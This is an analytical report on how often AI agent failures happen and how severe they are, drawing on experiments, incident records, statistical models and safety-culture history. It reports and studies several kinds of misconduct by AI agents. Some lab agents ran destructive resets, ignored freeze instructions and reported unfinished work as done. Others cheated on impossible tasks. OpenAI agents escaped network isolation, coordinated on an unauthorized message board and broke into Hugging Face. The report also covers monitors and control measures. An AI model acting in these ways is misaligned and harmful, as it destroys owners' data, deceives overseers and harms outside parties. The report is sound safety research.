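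*Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) offers further evidence that agents rarely both report a problem and cheat. Agents that could report a problem to a human did so in 16.4% of runs, and they didn't cheat in 152 of those 154 runs (98.7%). This doesn't by itself show that the reporting channel prevented cheating, because these agents might have behaved well without it. The before-and-after comparison in *ImpossibleBench* is stronger evidence.

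In *Low Reasoning Effort Is Enough for Routine Office Work by Language-Model Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) found no violations in 840 runs. They gave two versions of GPT-5.6 a set of 14 office tasks, such as processing invoices and refunds, at either low or maximum reasoning effort. One item in each queue was impossible to complete within the rules. The agents had a forbidden tool that would have completed it, but none used it.

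The result is reassuring about clear, routine work, but the 840 runs are less conclusive than they seem. Each combination of model, reasoning level and task version had only 56 or 84 runs, so the true violation rate for a combination could be as high as 5.2% or 3.5%, respectively. In some versions, the agents were also supposed to learn that using the forbidden tool would count toward their target, but they learned this while the item was still open in only 30 runs, 28 of them at maximum reasoning. None of those 30 runs had a violation, but a true rate of nearly 10% would still be plausible.

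OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion seems to show the opposite. Bouke reads its chart as showing that almost no agents joined the unauthorized message board at the three lowest reasoning settings, while about 7% did at the highest. He suggests that the office study found no such increase because its software blocked the forbidden tools, but Xu and Wu describe tools that would have worked. More likely, the office agents could set the impossible item aside and still complete the queue correctly, while many of OpenAI's agents had an impossible task and no acceptable way to stop. More reasoning may add risk only when an agent has no good way to stop, but no experiment here varies both the amount of reasoning and whether the agent has such a way.

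### Two weeks with agents in a live laboratory

Simulations leave out the confusion of several people talking to the same agent. To include it, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents in a live laboratory in February 2026 for their paper *Agents of Chaos*. The agents had email accounts, a chat server, long-term memory and unrestricted command-line access. Twenty researchers spent two weeks using the agents and trying to break them. They documented agents that obeyed strangers, disclosed private information, ran destructive commands and reported finishing work they had not finished.

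In the first case, a researcher asked Ash, an agent she didn't own, to keep a made-up password secret, and later to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, but its broad access let it reset its whole email setup, which it described as a "nuclear" option. She approved the reset twice. Ash carried it out and lost access to its mail. The loss fell on its owner, who hadn't approved the reset.

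This case suggests that giving an agent another tool can sometimes reduce harm. Ash had broad access but no tool for deleting a single message. Adding that tool would have made the drastic reset unnecessary, and removing the broad access would have prevented it. The double confirmation didn't help because Ash asked the wrong person.

The study shows that these failures can happen with real software and real email accounts. It can't show how common they are, and Shapira and colleagues did not set out to estimate that. The participants were trying to cause trouble, and the setup went against OpenClaw's advice not to let untrusted people talk to an agent. The study also had no comparison group with narrower permissions.

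The agents also acted on their own initiative much less than their access allowed. OpenClaw can wake an agent every half hour to look for work, but these agents rarely used that feature to pursue a goal. They usually asked people for detailed instructions, and most of their actions followed a human request. The failures are therefore better evidence about broad access and confused authority than about long periods without supervision.

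### Why a team can do worse than one agent

Companies increasingly divide work among several agents, which changes what each one is responsible for. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared single agents with teams built from the same Claude model. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient, but no program could do both. The team had a manager and eight programmers, each responsible for one part.

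With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the team's programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The team would have missed about 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis in the test data. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but only 1 to 5 points for the two least capable models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps ranged from 12 to 17 points. Using a more capable model therefore does not reliably make a team safer or more dangerous.

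The main explanation is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. The programmers tended to work only on their own parts of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the complete program on real data, and less likely to fix a harmful result when they noticed one. In a statistical analysis, differences in testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the sepsis gap. The explanation fits the news task less well, because these behaviors consistently accounted for part of that gap only with Opus 4.7. The language model that labeled the behaviors had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to quote evidence for them.

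Neither having agents review each other's work nor giving them a group chat reliably helped. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent that was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. On the sepsis task, this combination brought every model's team back to about the level of a single agent.

The instructions asked these agents to save money as well as lives, so the teams broke no rule, but they balanced the two goals worse. Every programmer could edit the shared files, so their permissions were not especially narrow. Their narrow responsibilities were enough to remove a check that a single agent would often have made. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had nearly the opposite problem, cooperating far more than OpenAI intended. All the teams in this study used Claude models, so other companies' models might behave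 differently.

### Whether the violations were costly

Together, these experiments suggest that an agent inclined to work around an obstacle can do damage only if it has access to something valuable and nothing blocks it. Missing limits make the attempt more likely, and a working option to stop can make it less likely. The experiments are good evidence about how often violations happen but much weaker evidence about severity, because most record only whether a violation happened. Ying and colleagues, for example, count a canceled meeting and a permanently deleted set of records equally.

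The sepsis task comes closer to measuring harm because its score depends on how many patients the program misses. Rabanser and colleagues go further by scoring severity separately from frequency. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks, one of which simulates airline customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. The newest models broke the rules markedly less often than older ones. Most violations were of low to moderate severity, and severe ones were rare. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

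Three features of the method could hide serious harm. GPT-4o graded each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions described scores from 6 to 8 as high severity, with exposed personal data as an example, but the researchers counted those scores as medium in the final measure. The airline benchmark also had only 26 usable tasks, which each model attempted five times. If an agent did something disastrous once in a thousand runs, 130 runs would have only about a 12% chance of including it. Finally, the agents could only change bookings and refunds, so the benchmark couldn't capture actions such as deleting a company's database.

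Every model had the same tools on this benchmark. This limits the result, but it also means the fall in violations probably reflects better models. Those models could still cause worse losses in real use if people trusted them with more valuable systems.

Other studies use "severity" to mean something different. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), a model grades misconduct from 0 to 5, with scores of 3 and above reserved for intentional and concerning behavior. Like METR's scale, this one ranks conduct rather than damage. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) uses a scale much closer to actual harm, on which 50 means mild, easily reversed disruption and 100 means serious damage that is difficult to reverse. But the researchers searched for ordinary requests that could lead to severe harm, so their scores can't show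 how severe a typical failure is.

*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes the severity of agent failures as heavy-tailed, meaning that most failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic. This is consistent with both the mild violations in the airline benchmark and the much more severe failures in the user complaints that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, since people seldom report trivial failures. In those complaints, 68% of failures during setup and configuration caused high or critical damage, compared with about 60% of failures overall. Greater access may explain the difference, since setup often requires deep access to a computer's files, but users may also be more likely to report such failures.

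Even Bouke's proposed standard for reporting experiments has no field for the size of a loss, though it does cover whether anyone recovered from an unauthorized effect.

None of these experiments both varies how often a person checks the agent and measures the damage the agent does. The option to flag a task comes closest, but it lets the agent decide when to involve a human. A more direct test would give one model the same database, tools and tasks in two conditions. A person would approve every command in one condition and see only the finished work in the other. Researchers could then compare how many records were lost in each condition and how many hours it took to restore them. They would need many runs, because if one run in a thousand ended in a serious loss, 3,000 runs per condition would produce only about three such losses in each.

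## Statistical models of severity, exposure and autonomy

Experiments can show that missing limits or broader tools make violations more likely, but not whether failures in real use have become worse since 2023. Answering that question would require several separate measurements, because people who say severity is rising may mean different things.

### Four factors in total harm

For agents that act through tools, the total harm to expect in a year is:

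harm = N × a × b × L

- N is exposure, counted here in actions.
- a is the chance that an action is an out-of-scope attempt.
- b is the chance that such an attempt takes effect.
- L is the average loss when one does.

An out-of-scope attempt does not require bad intent, so the PocketOS deletion counts even if the agent thought it was working in staging.

Here is an invented example in which the factors move in different directions.

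| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Actions (N) | 10 million | 100 million |
| Chance of an out-of-scope attempt (a) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Chance that an attempt takes effect (b) | 10% | 10% |
| Average loss (L) | $500 | $1,000 |
| Failures | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Total harm | $500,000 | $5 million |
| Harm per action | 5 cents | 5 cents |

A newspaper could truthfully report that total harm rose tenfold and the average failure became twice as harmful, while the agents' developer could truthfully reply that the agents were half as likely to overstep and each action was no riskier for customers.

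The average failure is getting worse only if L is rising, whereas harm per use depends on a × b × L. The size of the worst failure depends on how widely losses vary around L and on the number of failures, N × a × b. If autonomy causes more harm, removing human checks should raise a, b or L, all else being equal. The formula has no term for tolerance, but a company that loosens an agent's permissions would probably raise b.

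The average loss per failure can also rise because agents got safer. Suppose agents that send reminders cause 1,000 failures a year costing $1 each, and agents that manage databases cause ten costing $10,000 each. The average failure costs $100. If the reminder agents improve and cause only 100 failures, the average rises to $910, even though no agent became more dangerous and total harm fell slightly. A study therefore has to compare failures within the same kind of work.

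The formula does not cover the deaths linked to chatbots, since a chatbot can harm someone without crossing a technical boundary. To cover harm through persuasion, a and b would have to be the chance of a harmful reply and the chance that it hurts the reader.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that people in the United States sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. It estimates that the chatbot encouraged the thoughts or failed to discourage them in about 2.4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of conversations with bad replies therefore rose about 1.7-fold, but their share fell from 60% to about 33%.

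These estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every company's chatbots. After accounting for the uncertainty, Mengesha and colleagues give a 59% probability that use grew while harm per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that harm per conversation rose. The remaining 31% covers trends too weak to classify. A bad reply is also very different from a death, so the estimate does not include how much harm the replies did.

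Counting the same kind of conversation in the AI Incident Database gives a very different result, two in 2024 and at least 10,000 in 2025. Nearly all of the increase comes from two entries, each describing a problem across many users or chatbots. The team could not classify the trend for cyberattacks and deepfake scams, partly because failed attacks go unreported.

### How the risk of escape builds up

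An agent that works for longer without supervision has more chances to do something it shouldn't. Bouke's *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* offers a model of how this risk accumulates. It divides a run into attempts, such as turns or tool calls, up to a maximum of K. On each attempt, the run can end in one of three ways:

- The agent completes the task within its limits, with probability s.
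- It stops safely, for example by asking a human for help, with probability g.
- It causes an effect outside its limits, which Bouke calls an escape, with probability e.

These probabilities are hazards, meaning that each applies only if the run is still going. The escape hazard is itself a product:

e = a × b

Here a is the chance that the agent tries something out of scope on a given attempt, and b is the chance that its surroundings let it succeed. If the surroundings block the agent, the run continues and it may try again.

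For an escape to happen on the third attempt, the run must first survive two attempts without ending. If h = s + g + e is the total chance of an ending on each attempt, the chance of this is e × (1 − h)². Adding up the chances for every attempt gives the cumulative chance of escape:

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

Suppose completion and escape each have a 1% chance per attempt and the run cannot end in any other way, so e = s = 0.01 and h = 0.02. After 10 attempts, the chance of an escape is:

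(0.01/0.02) × (1 − 0.98^10) ≈ 9%

After 100 attempts, about 43% of runs have ended in an escape. This share can never exceed 50%, because escapes make up half of all endings. If the owner let this agent run ten times as long before checking on it, almost five times as many runs would end in an escape, even though the agent's behavior on each attempt had not changed.

But the chance of completing the task also rises from 9% to 43% in the longer runs, so there is one escape per completed task at either length. Longer runs look far more dangerous when escapes are counted per run, but not when they are counted per attempt or per completed task. A study of autonomy that reported only one of these rates could easily mislead readers.

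The option to stop matters most on long runs. If the same agent also had a 2% chance of stopping safely on each attempt, its risk of escape would fall from 43% to 25% over 100 attempts, but only from 9% to 8% over ten. Impossible tasks raise the risk because the agent cannot end the run by completing them. If it also cannot stop safely (s = g = 0), the risk over 100 attempts is 63%, and escape is certain if the run continues indefinitely.

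OpenAI's figures on the Hugging Face intrusion fit this pattern. Bouke calculates that the agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss a task on their message board if no model had ever solved it. This ratio compares the shares of tasks discussed, not hazards, because OpenAI did not publish the number of attempts.

An owner can also use the model to set a limit on how long to leave an agent alone. With e = s = 0.01, an owner who will accept at most a 5% risk of escape can allow five attempts. Halving e raises the limit to ten, whether the developer halves a by training the agent to overstep less often or the customer halves b by tightening permissions.

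Running several agents raises the risk again. If ten independent agents each have a 9% chance of escaping, the chance that at least one does is about 62%. If the agents influence one another, that chance could be anywhere from 9% to 91%. Real agents may not be independent, as the UK AI Security Institute's test showed.

The calculations above assume that the hazards stay constant during a run, which is doubtful. An agent may become more likely to cheat after repeated failures, or behave differently if it has information about how many attempts remain. Bouke's general formula allows the hazards to change, but using it that way would require measuring them at each point in the run.

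The model also ends with the first escape, so it leaves out any later damage or recovery. An escape into an empty folder counts the same as one that deletes a production database. The model can therefore help explain how often agents fail, but L has to come from other evidence.

### Why the worst failure on record misleads

More failures tend to produce a larger record loss even if agents are no more dangerous, and how much larger depends on how common extreme losses are. A standard model for heavy-tailed losses is the Pareto distribution, in which the chance that a loss exceeds x is:

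P(loss > x) = (m/x)^α

Here m is the smallest loss counted, and a lower α means that extreme losses are more common. Among n failures, the expected number of losses above x is n × (m/x)^α. The typical maximum is roughly the level that one failure is expected to exceed, so setting this number to 1 gives:

typical maximum = m × n^(1/α)

Ten times as many failures therefore multiply the typical maximum by 10^(1/α). With a smallest loss of $100, the results are:

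| α | Typical maximum of 1,000 failures | Typical maximum of 10,000 failures | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $1 million | 10 times |
| 2 | About $3,200 | $10,000 | About 3.2 times |

If extreme losses were much rarer, as in an exponential distribution, the typical maximum would grow by only about a third. Agent failures are probably closer to the heavy-tailed case, but few public records include the size of the loss, so there is no good estimate of α.

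Growth in use alone could therefore produce a series of record-breaking failures. If the number of failures grew fivefold, roughly as Codex's user base did in early 2026, the typical maximum severity would rise fivefold with α = 1 and about 2.2-fold with α = 2.

A very heavy tail can make the average misleading as well. When α is 1 or less, the Pareto distribution has no finite average, and the average of observed losses tends to climb as more failures are recorded. Real losses have an upper limit, but their average could still rise for a long time before stabilizing.

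A better test is the share of failures with losses above a fixed amount, such as $100,000. With α = 1 and a smallest loss of $100, this share is one in 1,000 regardless of how many failures there are. A rise to two in 1,000 would mean the tail had become heavier. But this would be hard to detect, because 10,000 failures a year would include about 20 such losses instead of 10, a difference that could be due to chance.

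### What driverless cars show

Driverless cars are one of the few autonomous systems for which reliable incident rates can be calculated. US regulators require their operators to report crashes, and one operator, Waymo, also publishes its mileage. The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) examined 56.7 million miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo had significantly lower rates than human drivers for crashes that caused any reported injury, set off an airbag, or involved a suspected serious injury or worse.

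Waymo has since applied the study's methods to the 271.3 million miles driven through June 2026. This table gives the company's figures per million miles, alongside estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

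Waymo's cars had fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and a smaller share of those crashes were serious, at roughly 2% compared with nearly 6%. The 2% figure is uncertain because Waymo's cars had only about three serious crashes.

An independent study gives similar results. In *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving highly automated vehicles. They judged that a reasonable person would have told the police about only 22% of them. The share was low because companies had to report even trivial contact. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 0.28 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.49 for human drivers.

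Dividing crashes by miles driven reverses the trend in the study's yearly figures. Waymo's driverless cars had 16 crashes worth reporting to the police in 2023 and 47 in 2024, but the rate fell from 1.75 to 1.18 per million miles because mileage grew even faster.

The two sources also give different injury rates for the same company, 0.67 and 0.28. The periods differ, but much of the gap probably comes from definitions. Waymo counts any alleged injury, while Teoh and colleagues generally left out crashes in which someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Changing the definition of failure halfway through a study of agents could accidentally create a trend of this size.

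Even 50 million miles are too few to learn much about fatal crashes. Waymo's cars had none in the study, but human drivers would have had only about one over the same distance.

Driving is also one of the few areas where researchers can check news-based incident records against mandatory reports. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared autonomous-vehicle cases in the AI Incident Database with the collisions that companies had to report to California. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.12, where 1 would be perfect. The researchers also sorted each month into a phase, such as rapid expansion, and the two sources agreed only slightly more often than chance.

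This suggests that news coverage may be a poor measure of agent failures. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because most of the collisions reported to California were too minor to interest a journalist, so the news might track serious crashes better. Abraham and colleagues also found that the number of incidents in the database stayed flat while incidents per mile declined, though the decline could be due to chance.

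Without mileage data, researchers can still compare the mix of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does this for every company that reports driverless crashes, and acknowledges that the method gives no information about crash rates. Similarly, the shares of different kinds of agent failure don't show how often agents fail.

### What does not carry over from driving

Researchers studying agents could copy the fixed crash definitions, the mandatory reports and the separate rates for each level of severity. They would also have to distinguish the number of incidents from the number of agents involved. Waymo gives the example of two cars that each drive 100 miles and then collide. Counting crashes gives a rate of one per 200 miles, while counting crashed cars gives one per 100 miles. The gap can be much larger with agents, as in the Hugging Face intrusion, a single incident that involved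 700 agents.

A mile is also a much more consistent unit than an action. Miles vary in difficulty, and Waymo adjusts its comparison for where its cars drive. But one agent action may read a file while another deletes a company's records, and counting each as one unit of exposure would hide most of the difference in risk.

Losses from agents could also have a much heavier tail than losses from cars. A car crash mainly hurts people nearby, whereas one command from an agent can disrupt every customer of a company, and a flaw in a popular model could affect thousands of companies at once.

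Waymo's record shows that an autonomous system can do less harm per unit of use than people doing the same job. But it does not show how harm changes when the same system gets more or less supervision. The result also applies only to Waymo, which chose to publish its mileage and did not drive on freeways during the independent study. Nearly half of its cars in the more serious crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to injure.

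Aviation is another common model for AI incident reporting, and a United Nations scientific panel has called for AI to adopt the kind of reporting that aviation and medicine use. However, Kumar and colleagues note NASA's warning that reports to its voluntary aviation safety system cannot show how often events happen or give a stable trend. People choose what to report, and their willingness to report can change. A voluntary system for agents could still help companies learn about new kinds of failure, but it would not show whether failures are becoming more severe.

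### A study that could measure the trend

A workable study would start with a severity scale that stays fixed throughout and measures only consequences. It would record injuries, money lost, people affected and hours of repair work separately, much as MIT's tracker separates types of harm. The scale should have no upper limit, unlike the one Rabanser and colleagues use.

Researchers should grade each failure when it first becomes known and again after about three months, because early reports can overstate a loss, as they did for PocketOS. They should also record whether anyone could reverse the damage and what the recovery cost.

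The people who grade the failures should not know when each one happened or how autonomous the system was. Otherwise they might grade a 2026 agent more harshly because they expect it to be dangerous. One team could write summaries that state only who lost what, and another team could grade them in random order. Graders could still sometimes guess the date or the level of autonomy, since a chatbot from early 2023 is unlikely to have deleted a cloud database.

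Blind coding also cannot make up for details missing from the published reports. A second coder answered questions about Bouke's 22 incidents without seeing the original answers. Agreement was 0.74 out of 1 on whether several agents had worked together, but only 0.33 on whether the agent could have completed its task within its limits, mostly because the reports did not make this clear.

To measure exposure, companies would have to count runs, actions and hours at each level of autonomy over the same months as the failures. The levels could be human approval of every command, supervision with the option to interrupt, and review only at the end. Companies would also need to record what each agent could access, because people tend to grant autonomy where little can go wrong.

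The logs should include near misses and blocked attempts. Suppose agents made 1,000 out-of-scope attempts last year, of which 100 succeeded, and 2,000 this year, of which 50 succeeded. Attempts doubled, but reported incidents would halve because better barriers cut the success rate from 10% to 2.5%. A customer with weaker barriers would be in more danger than before.

Bouke proposes logging every attempt, along with whether it was in scope, whether it took effect, and whether the agent tried to stop. None of the 102 evaluations in his audit recorded everything the model needs. In 79 of them, running out of attempts counted as an ordinary failure, and only 26 released any step-by-step records. If agents hid their actions, the estimates of a and e would be too low, so the logs should come from a system the agents cannot edit.

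To isolate the effect of autonomy, researchers would also run one model on the same tasks with and without requiring approval for every command, under narrow and broad permissions. Repeating the tests every year with old and new models would show whether the models themselves had changed.

Detecting a rise in the rate of serious losses from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 runs per setting, by the usual statistical standards. If each run had 40 commands, people would have to approve 92,000 commands in each setting that required approval. Detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% takes about 23,500 runs per setting.

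A company could get more realistic data by randomly assigning consenting customers to different levels of supervision. This would avoid the main weakness of Anthropic's comparison between manual approval and auto mode, which is that users chose the mode themselves.

These measurements would allow more specific tests of the five claims about severity.

| Claim | Pattern that would support it | Pattern that would count against it |
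|---|---|---|
| The worst failures are getting worse | A growing share of failures exceeds a fixed high loss | The share stays flat, and record losses grow only as fast as the number of failures predicts |
| The average failure is getting worse | Blind grades rise among agents doing the same kind of work | Grades rise only because the mix of work changed, or do not rise at all |
| Harm per unit of use is rising | Loss after recovery rises both per action and per completed task | Total loss grows no faster than use by either measure |
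| Greater autonomy causes the rise | The same model with the same permissions causes more loss when people check it less, and such use has grown | Fewer checks make no difference in a test large enough to detect one |
| People tolerate worse failures | Companies make weaker corrections than they once did after failures with the same grade | Corrections after such failures are as strong as before, or stronger |

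A study would have to vary both permissions and supervision because the effect of one may depend on the other. An agent that can delete a production database may do far more damage alone than under constant supervision, while an agent that can only read files may do no more. If so, averaging the two would suggest that autonomy has a modest effect on every agent, when it has a large effect on some and none on others.

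## How developers and users responded to failures

The best evidence on whether companies and users have come to tolerate worse AI failures is what they changed after something went wrong and how they responded to warnings that came before any serious harm.

### What would show rising tolerance

NASA's loss of a second space shuttle, Columbia, is a documented example of normalization of deviance. Columbia broke up in February 2003 because insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces how NASA came to accept such strikes. The shuttle was designed not to shed any foam, but after the first incident, engineers decided that it could tolerate the damage, which set a precedent. NASA classed later strikes as "in-family", meaning within its experience. When a large piece of foam hit a booster in October 2002, managers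 gave the problem a lower status than earlier strikes. They set a deadline for corrective action that fell after the next launch, then postponed it until after Columbia's flight.

The pattern is present only when people notice a fault, the organization reclassifies it as acceptable and moves the limit to include it, and use continues or widens without a fix.

An organization can respond strongly to one danger while normalizing another. NASA stopped launches, sometimes for months, over faults it considered clear threats, such as wiring malfunctions, but kept flying despite foam strikes. Organizations can also normalize a danger they have tried to fix. Columbia Magazine describes how engineers added heat-resistant putty to the joints with eroding O-rings, and how each safe return made the repair look successful. A fix is good evidence against normalization only if it addresses the cause and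 has been tested.

Vaughan worked on the Columbia board's staff, so the board's report is not independent confirmation of the theory. The report's record of changing classifications and deadlines is still a useful guide to what to look for at AI companies.

### Longer chats with Bing

In February 2023, Microsoft limited Bing chats to five exchanges per session and 50 per day, explaining that very long sessions could confuse the model. Users wanted longer chats, and Microsoft soon raised the daily limit to 60 and then 100. On March 8, it raised the limits to 10 per session and 120 per day. *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (Digital Trends, 2023) quotes a Microsoft executive who credited steady engineering progress. *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* (Okemwa, 2023) reports that the limits were 30 per session and 300 per day by June 1.

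The session limit rose sixfold in less than four months, but Microsoft had also changed the software. gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns* describes a tagging system that helped the model distinguish the user's words from search results and its own replies. If long chats confused the model, the tags addressed the cause more directly than a limit did. gHacks treats the increase to eight exchanges as a sign that the tags worked, but Microsoft could have raised the limit just because users asked. The rate of hostile replies before and after each increase would be much better evidence of whether the tags worked.

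This is a weak example of normalization, because Microsoft let people talk to the chatbot for longer but did not decide that insults were acceptable. Its approach to testing may be more revealing. *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* explains that internal testing would not typically find such long sessions, and that the company was testing in public to discover unusual cases. Testing in public is fairly reasonable when the likely failure is a rude reply, but much less so when the likely failure is a deleted database.

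### Replit's fix and its more autonomous agent

Fortune reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion of Jason Lemkin's database "unacceptable". Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent could plan but not change anything. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that Lemkin would also receive compensation.

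Lemkin's company, SaaStr, concluded in *Replit's new release address most of the challenges we hit vibe coding* that the separate databases Replit introduced would have prevented the deletion. Replit also gave the agent access to Replit's internal documentation, to make the agent less likely to deny that rollback existed. But these changes did not fix the agent's tendency to ignore instructions. The agent had ignored eleven warnings in capital letters, and users still had no way to enforce a code freeze.

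The fix seems to have lasted. Replit's documentation page *Production databases* describes a separate production database for each published app. This is worth checking because organizations do not always maintain or complete their fixes. Vaughan describes how some of the improvements NASA made after Challenger eroded over time, while its new safety office never received the direct authority that investigators had recommended.

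Less than two months after the deletion, Replit (2025) launched Agent 3, which could work alone for up to 200 minutes. AiNews' *Replit Launches Agent 3, Its Most Autonomous AI Developer Yet* gives limits of 2 and 20 minutes for the two earlier versions. This time, use widened after a fix. In Bouke's model, Replit made a bad action less likely to reach live data but gave the agent many more chances to take one. Whether customers were safer overall depends on which change had the larger effect.

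Replit also had commercial reasons to expand. That week, Replit (2025) announced $250 million in new funding and said its annualized revenue had grown from $2.8 million to $150 million in less than a year. Much of that growth probably came before the deletion, so it is poor evidence that the deletion didn't bother customers.

Lemkin told Fortune that AI systems "lie" and that this was "as much a feature as a bug", which sounds like accepting a known fault as normal. But expecting an agent to be wrong can also make a user more careful. Lemkin concluded that he should have challenged the agent's claim about the database, and SaaStr advised companies to use such tools only for prototypes and non-critical applications.

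### Similar failures at other companies

Amazon tightened its review process after the Kiro outage, but it is hard to say how much this would help. According to Wang and colleagues, Kiro had already bypassed a two-person sign-off, and it could bypass an additional review too if its permissions let it go around the reviewers. Amazon attributed the outage to a misconfigured role, which suggests that narrower permissions would be a more direct fix.

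Replit's fix did not protect customers of other companies, and an agent deleted PocketOS's production database nine months after the Replit deletion. SaaStr had already publicly recommended that agents have no direct access to production without explicit, temporary authorization.

This recurrence is better evidence that companies are slow to learn from each other's failures than that any of them lowered its standards. PocketOS may never have considered the risk before it lost its data. The result for customers is much the same either way, but the remedies differ. Safer default settings and shared incident reports would help a company that doesn't know about a risk, while a company that has accepted the risk needs someone with the authority to stop it.

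### The warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

OpenAI's handling of its agents in the weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion is the best test of Vaughan's theory, because its staff saw several warnings before an outside company suffered harm. Most of the trouble described in OpenAI's technical report involved Artifactory, the server that agents used to install software.

| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
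|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders handling the July outage did not know about the board |
| June 27 | A security tool detected network scanning, which staff traced to a hacking evaluation and the message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity took Artifactory down, and staff found that someone had gained administrator control | OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it and closed the routes it knew about |
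| July 7 | None | Cyber evaluations resumed |

The agents reached the internet again just after midnight on July 8, through a different flaw, and set up a new message board that afternoon. They broke into Hugging Face between July 11 and 13.

The early warnings came when agents ran into ordinary obstacles. On May 8, during training, an agent needed files from Google Drive for a spreadsheet task but had no internet access. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note on the server asking other agents to upload it. By May 26, agents were using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet, relying partly on information from one another's notes.

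OpenAI's repairs in July fixed only part of the problem. The company removed a shared password, blocked the vulnerable routes and reported the flaw to Artifactory's developer. But the research model behind most of the later intrusion had trained while the message board and internet access were available, and OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded such workarounds. Rebuilding the server did not change what the model had learned. Many evaluation tasks were also still impossible, so agents still had a reason to look for workarounds.

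### How well the sequence fits Vaughan's pattern

The June 27 decision to let the run continue most closely resembles NASA's first decision to fly with a known anomaly. Staff knew that agents were communicating through an unintended channel and using Artifactory to reach other parts of the network. Eight days later, OpenAI was dealing with an administrator-level compromise.

The July case fits less well because OpenAI took the server down and repaired it rather than continuing without a fix. But it treated the problem as a set of security flaws, and its leaders did not recognize the significance of agents working together. The Columbia board made a similar criticism of NASA's engineers, who knew what was happening to the foam and the O-rings but never understood why.

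Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy also fits only partly. It describes how an organization's structure hides the seriousness of a problem from the people responsible for oversight. Everyone at NASA knew about the foam and O-ring problems but underestimated them. OpenAI had a more basic failure to pass on information. The leaders handling the July outage did not know that the message board existed, although one team had seen it in May and on-call staff had identified it in June.

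Another difference is that NASA's standards shifted over years of successful flights, while the intrusion came only about six weeks after the first successful internet access in May. There is no public evidence that OpenAI formally raised its limit for acceptable agent behavior, or that staff cited earlier harmless episodes as a reason to continue. This looks more like poor escalation followed by an inadequate fix than the gradual drift Vaughan describes, though the reasoning behind the June 27 decision could change that judgment.

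Hindsight could also make the decision look worse than it was. Letting one run continue would be an understandable mistake if on-call staff had investigated a hundred similar alerts that month and the other 99 were harmless, but much harder to excuse if they had never seen agents communicate this way before.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion to agents that cheated, persisted with seemingly impossible tasks, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. It also cites missing safeguards and weak escalation. It acknowledges that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, slightly firmer wording than the "could have" in the technical report published the same day.

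After the intrusion, OpenAI stopped the evaluation and shut down the research model. It paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful behavior, on its latest models intended for release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI also delayed its Astra model, which it has since released. Agents that run untrusted code now work behind two separate layers of network isolation, and OpenAI is training models to ask for help or stop when a task is broken.

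OpenAI also extended its monitoring of written reasoning to all training and evaluation in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But staff had received an alert two weeks before the breach and let the evaluation continue, so better detection alone would not have been enough to prevent it.

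A new rule addresses that decision more directly. For the most severe alerts, responders should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Whether the rule would have stopped the June run depends on how severe the alert would have seemed. OpenAI is also defining which teams must respond and who can stop or restart a run, the kind of authority that NASA's safety office lacked.

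These measures address most of the causes OpenAI identified, but their effectiveness is largely unproven. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) warn that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. After the July repairs, for example, agents found another flaw within about a day of the restart.

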